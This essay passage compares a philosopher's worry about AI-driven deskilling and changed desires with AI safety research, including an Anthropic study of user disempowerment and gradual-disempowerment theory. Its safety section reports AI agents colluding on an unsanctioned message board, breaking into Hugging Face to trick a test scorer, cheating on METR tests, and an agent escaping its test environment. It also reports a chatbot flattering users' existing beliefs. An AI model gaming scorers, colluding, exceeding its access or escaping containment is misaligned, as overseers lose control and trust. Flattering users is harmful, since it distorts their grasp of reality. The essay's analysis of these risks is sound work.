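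So the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one the summary attributes to Barba-Kay. People who let AI do a task often learn less from it, at least in the short run. Deskilling may still be pervasive, but nobody can yet say how widespread it is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned.

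### Skill and agency

Losing a skill is different from losing agency, the capacity to choose aims and act on them. Boyd tells the story of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of seventy in a Louisiana prison, who lost his chance of a parole hearing because an algorithm had given him the wrong risk score, although his skills had not changed. Boyd also describes Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student who uses AI to describe what is in front of her and to put maths problems into a form her screen reader can handle. She can plainly do more of what she wants, though somebody might say she has failed to acquire a skill, such as asking strangers for help.

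Boyd reports that ChatGPT at first restored the poet Meghan O'Rourke's sense of agency, because it helped her manage a chronic illness that left her with little energy. But as she trained the chatbot to imitate her style, she began to feel "as if a ghost with silky syntax had colonized my brain". She still knew how to write but was no longer sure that the writing came from her.

The Point's reviewer reads Barba-Kay as saying that if people stop thinking and judging, it will be because they have embraced robotic thinking, not because robots have done all the work. This is his deepest worry, and quiz scores and tests of polyp detection can't measure it. Boyd cites a study that comes closer. Anthropic's researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a potential for "severe disempowerment", in which a user's own judgement is fundamentally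 compromised, in one of every few thousand conversations, and mild cases in about one in sixty, which would be about 25,000 conversations in the sample.

In his Atlantic essay *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah takes deskilling seriously but doesn't think every case is a loss. He argues, in a passage that MindBlog's *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025) reprints, that human capability belongs to networks of people as well as to individuals. No single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others, and nobody feels diminished by this. On that view, needing a chatbot to write a cover letter may be no worse than being unable to mine graphite.

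Appiah does fear what he calls "constitutive de-skilling", the erosion of judgement, imagination and empathy. *On deskilling, policy work, and good parties* (2025), from the newsletter Petit Fours, quotes his description of people who learn to frame questions as the system prefers and to choose from its menu of replies. This is very nearly what Barba-Kay means by robotic thinking. If they disagree at all, it would be about whether losing the skill of writing counts as constitutive de-skilling. Most people could let a chatbot draft a complaint to the gas company without losing anything. But people often find out what they think by trying to write it down, and someone who always hands that over has given up some practice in judging. Appiah's distinction separates these two kinds of writing, which Barba-Kay's general case against AI doesn't do.

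The pencil example is less comforting than it looks, because somebody in the network still knows how to mine the graphite. But if nearly everyone lets a chatbot draft their difficult letters, few people may be left who can tell when it has drafted one badly.

Boyd considers another defence of AI, which he calls perhaps the best argument that it will be good for the mind. Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, and on this argument AI is an electric bicycle, which can take its rider farther or let her coast. Shen and Tamkin's results fit the comparison well, since people with the same chatbot did well or badly depending on how much of the work they did themselves. But Boyd doesn't settle on this view, and he also endorses Barba-Kay's claim that technologies can become "second natures", or habits that people hardly notice, when a whole culture adopts them.

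If that is true, the electric bicycle is a riskier purchase, because a rider who wants to stay fit has to notice when she is coasting. Shen and Tamkin's participants apparently did notice, since those who used the chatbot reported learning less than the others did, and they were right. But most of them had been programming for years and knew what it was like to learn without a chatbot, a comparison that a child who has always learned with one can't make.

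## How does his worry relate to AI safety?

AI safety researchers study how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work concerns misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that some systems cheated on its tests even though their written reasoning showed they knew users wouldn't want this (*June August 2025 progress report*, 2025). People would lose control of such a system if it also became too capable for them to correct or shut down. Misuse is a separate problem, because the AI may do exactly what its user wants, such as helping him break into a hospital's computers.

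In July 2026, misaligned AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI was testing how well these could hack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside researchers who investigated for METR, writes in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report (reprinted by beSpacific, 2026). They looked mostly at one week of the agents' behaviour and did not assess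 the company's safeguards.

Barba-Kay's argument adds little to this case, because he worries about AI that does as it is told. The agents did something nobody had asked for, and they didn't have to change anyone's desires to do it. He doesn't discuss human extinction or AI regulation in the passages that Sacasas and the book's reviewers quote, so any account of his views on either would be a guess.

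### When the assistant does as it is told

Safety research is mostly about whether AI does what people want, while Barba-Kay is concerned with how AI changes what they want. Suppose Ruth and her brother share the care of their father and argue about it on the phone every Sunday. Ruth gets an AI assistant to handle the arrangements. It is honest and never oversteps, and she approves every message. The Sunday calls stop because there is nothing left to settle. Two years later her brother calls unexpectedly, and Ruth finds this a nuisance and asks the assistant to deal with it.

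The assistant has carried out every request as Ruth meant it, so it isn't misaligned in the ordinary sense. But she used to want to talk to her brother, and she lost that desire without ever choosing to.

An alignment researcher could reply that Ruth wants more than she asks for. At the start she would have said she hoped to stay close to her brother, and a well-aligned assistant would have taken this into account, perhaps by leaving the two of them a few things to argue about. On this view, the assistant did fail her, because it interpreted what she wanted too narrowly. This is a good reply, and it brings the two questions much closer together.

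It doesn't quite make them the same, because Ruth's wishes have changed and the assistant has to decide which ones to serve. Holding her to the earlier ones would keep her from changing her mind, and people sometimes drift away from their brothers for good reasons. But if the assistant serves the later ones, it goes along with a change it helped cause. Barba-Kay gives a reason to distrust the later wishes, but he can't simply trust the earlier ones either, since on his account Ruth's phone had been shaping her for years before she used the assistant.

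### Users who hand over their judgement

Some safety researchers have tried to measure something close to Ruth's problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations that Boyd cites. It counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Values here are deep guiding principles, not passing preferences. A transcript seldom reveals such principles, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether she is a good person gives it a chance to replace her judgement, whether or not it does.

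One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This check is lenient, because a rating of "mild" would pass whether the human had chosen "none", "mild" or "moderate".

The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the user's view of reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

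The chatbot distorted reality more often by agreeing with what users already believed than by making things up, which was rare. Users then built on its agreement, so they were really obeying themselves, as in Burton's example of the search engine. Other users asked the chatbot to write romantic messages word for word, and it told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some who sent its messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

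A few users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The chatbot was still doing what these users wanted, since it gave orders at their request, even though the arrangement looks like the opposite of Barba-Kay's ideal of obedience.

The study's best evidence for Barba-Kay is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This supports his reply to the Silicon Valley executive, since satisfaction seems to be a poor guide here. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer", in which case chatbots would be satisfying a desire people already had rather than creating a new one. The share of worrying conversations in the feedback data also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though different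 people may have started sending feedback.

The study probably couldn't have detected the change that worries Barba-Kay most. The researchers could count actual harm only when it showed in the same conversation, for instance when a user expressed regret. They found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They found no case in which a user had taken on value judgements that weren't her own. But somebody whose values had changed might have nothing to regret, so Ruth's conversations with her assistant would look healthy. The researchers themselves say that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they notice.

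The researchers also don't treat every lost skill as disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS can still see the world accurately and act on his values. They would object only if he lost a skill he needed to do one of those things. Barba-Kay could use this distinction to drop the weaker examples of deskilling and keep the important ones.

### Gradual disempowerment

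Safety researchers also have a theory of how people could lose control of society without any AI system attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by slowly eroding human influence over the economy, culture and other systems. AI outcompetes people as it gets better at their jobs and at making things like films and songs. Institutions then need people less, and people find it harder to make those institutions serve them, even if no one intends this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of the scenario, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities.

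This resembles Barba-Kay's story about the car, in which a convenience becomes a necessity without anyone planning it, but the loss is different. In a factory town where machines do the work, the owner doesn't mind if the workers go on strike. The workers still want what they always wanted, but they have lost the power to get it. Barba-Kay worries more about a town where the workers could still win a strike but no longer see why anyone would go to a union meeting.

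The two losses could easily reinforce each other. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with others who use AI assistants before they have to compete with AI working alone. If people with assistants win because they are faster, and the assistants distort their values, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even though a person still signs it. Competition also adds a reason to give up that is missing from Barba-Kay's example of the walker, who gives up only because walking is a nuisance. A solicitor may stop writing her own letters because she is losing clients.

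David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, shares both worries. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he describes AI "increasingly scripting [people's] lives for them" in the interests of companies and governments. He also thinks competition pushes people to produce ever more when they might be happier with their families. One of Sacasas's readers, who studies financial markets, suspects that such effects are easier to see in what people do together. She says AI can be "delicious" to the individual user and feel like a tool.

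Barba-Kay's argument has one advantage over the theory of gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Barba-Kay doesn't need that assumption, since his examples were search engines and Skype. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, people might keep most of their jobs, but his worry would still apply to Ruth, who already has her assistant.

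### Would limits on superintelligence help?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* opens with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and also mentions preserving individual agency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that AI companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The companies would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be or who would enforce it.

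Some people concerned with AI safety accept that alignment isn't enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Barba-Kay could agree with that conclusion, but while they fear that people won't be able to control AI, he fears that it is already steering them.

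Their limits would therefore do little to address his concern. Ruth's assistant doesn't have to be smarter than Ruth, and the chatbots in Anthropic's study came out in 2025 or earlier, so a cap on superintelligence would leave all of these products on sale.

But the proposal depends on human abilities, which ought to interest Barba-Kay. Altman says the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). By the same reasoning, the limits should fall if human capabilities shrink. Shen and Tamkin's chatbot users fell furthest behind on finding errors, a skill people need to monitor AI. Perplexity measures only the model, so it wouldn't show a decline in people's ability to check the model. OpenAI could fix this by also testing people's abilities without AI.

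Barba-Kay also has reason to like the idea of a shared rule. OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and Constantin quotes its statement that this came "at a real competitive cost". A company that holds back alone is much like the man who walks to work while everyone else drives. A rule that applied to all the companies would make it easier for each of them to hold back.

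A slower pace might also give people time to develop norms for using the technology. But the pauses so far have been short. Landymore reports that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. That may be long enough to fix a security problem, but people will need years to work out norms such as which letters they should write themselves.

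Changes to how companies train chatbots would probably help more. Companies still rely partly on people's immediate ratings of answers, and Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. A company could ask users a month later whether they were glad they had sent the message. This would identify the people who said "it wasn't me", but not Ruth, because she would say she was delighted.

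### MacLean on freedom

Aaron MacLean, a former classmate of Barba-Kay's, thinks the threat to freedom matters more than the threat from hostile AI. *Not Letting AI Master Us* (MacLean, 2025) borrows the idea that the digital revolution is "a second domestication of fire" from Barba-Kay's book, but the ranking of dangers is MacLean's own. He argues that a free country needs citizens who can think for themselves, that people learn to think by writing, and that students now let machines write for them, which he compares to sending a robot to the gym to lift an athlete's weights.

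He calls it "premature" to fear that a godlike AI will destroy humanity, partly because progress in language models seemed to him to be slowing in September 2025. That impression is now out of date, since AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by the end of November 2026. MacLean also assumed that an AI would need something like sentience before it could wreck the world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a long way from doing that, but they did their damage in pursuit of a test score, whether or not they were conscious.

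So MacLean's ranking has lost much of its support, but his argument about freedom hasn't. That argument never depended on AI progressing slowly, and better models make it more tempting for students to let AI do their thinking. He writes that AI may never become a superbeing "but we may choose to make it our master anyway". We could make that choice just as easily if AI did become a superbeing.

He is less consistent about what to do. He supports the Trump administration's pursuit of American dominance in AI because he thinks dependence on Chinese models would be worse. But the companies that win this race will also make better chatbots for the students he worries about. He also says that military tools such as the software behind a drone swarm are "neither good nor bad in themselves", the neutrality thesis that Barba-Kay rejects.

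MacLean wants small colleges to protect those students by banning screens and bringing back oral exams and in-class writing. That could work for those who attend, since they wouldn't have to resist chatbots alone. But he argued that political freedom needs citizens in general to think for themselves, and Deep Springs, the small college where Barba-Kay taught, has fewer than thirty students.
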